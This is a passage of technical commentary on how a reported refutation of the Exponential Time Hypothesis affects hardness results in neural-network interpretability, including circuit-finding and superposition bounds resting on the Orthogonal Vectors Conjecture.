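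In some of their results, Adolfi and colleagues show that a problem stays hard even when the circuit we are looking for is small. Such results usually depend on the assumption that certain parameterised problems, such as finding a clique of $k$ connected points in a graph, have no fast algorithm for small $k$. ETH implies this assumption, but the failure of ETH doesn't make the assumption false.

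The refutation makes no practical difference to analysing a network. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Adler and Shavit argued that, in superposition, a single layer can't save neurons unless the number of active features is limited. This result needs a caveat because their argument relied on the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, which says that no algorithm can find a perpendicular pair among $N$ on/off vectors much faster than by comparing all pairs. The main reason to believe this conjecture was that SETH implies it. The conjecture may still be true, and Brunner and colleagues note that a related hypothesis, about formulas with clauses of any length, remains open.

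That hypothesis still supports a version of the conjecture for vectors with many coordinates. A formula's variables can be split into two halves, and each setting of either half can be written as a vector with a 1 for every clause it fails to satisfy. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors have no 1 in the same place, which makes them perpendicular. A much faster way to find such pairs would therefore solve these formulas faster than the hypothesis allows.
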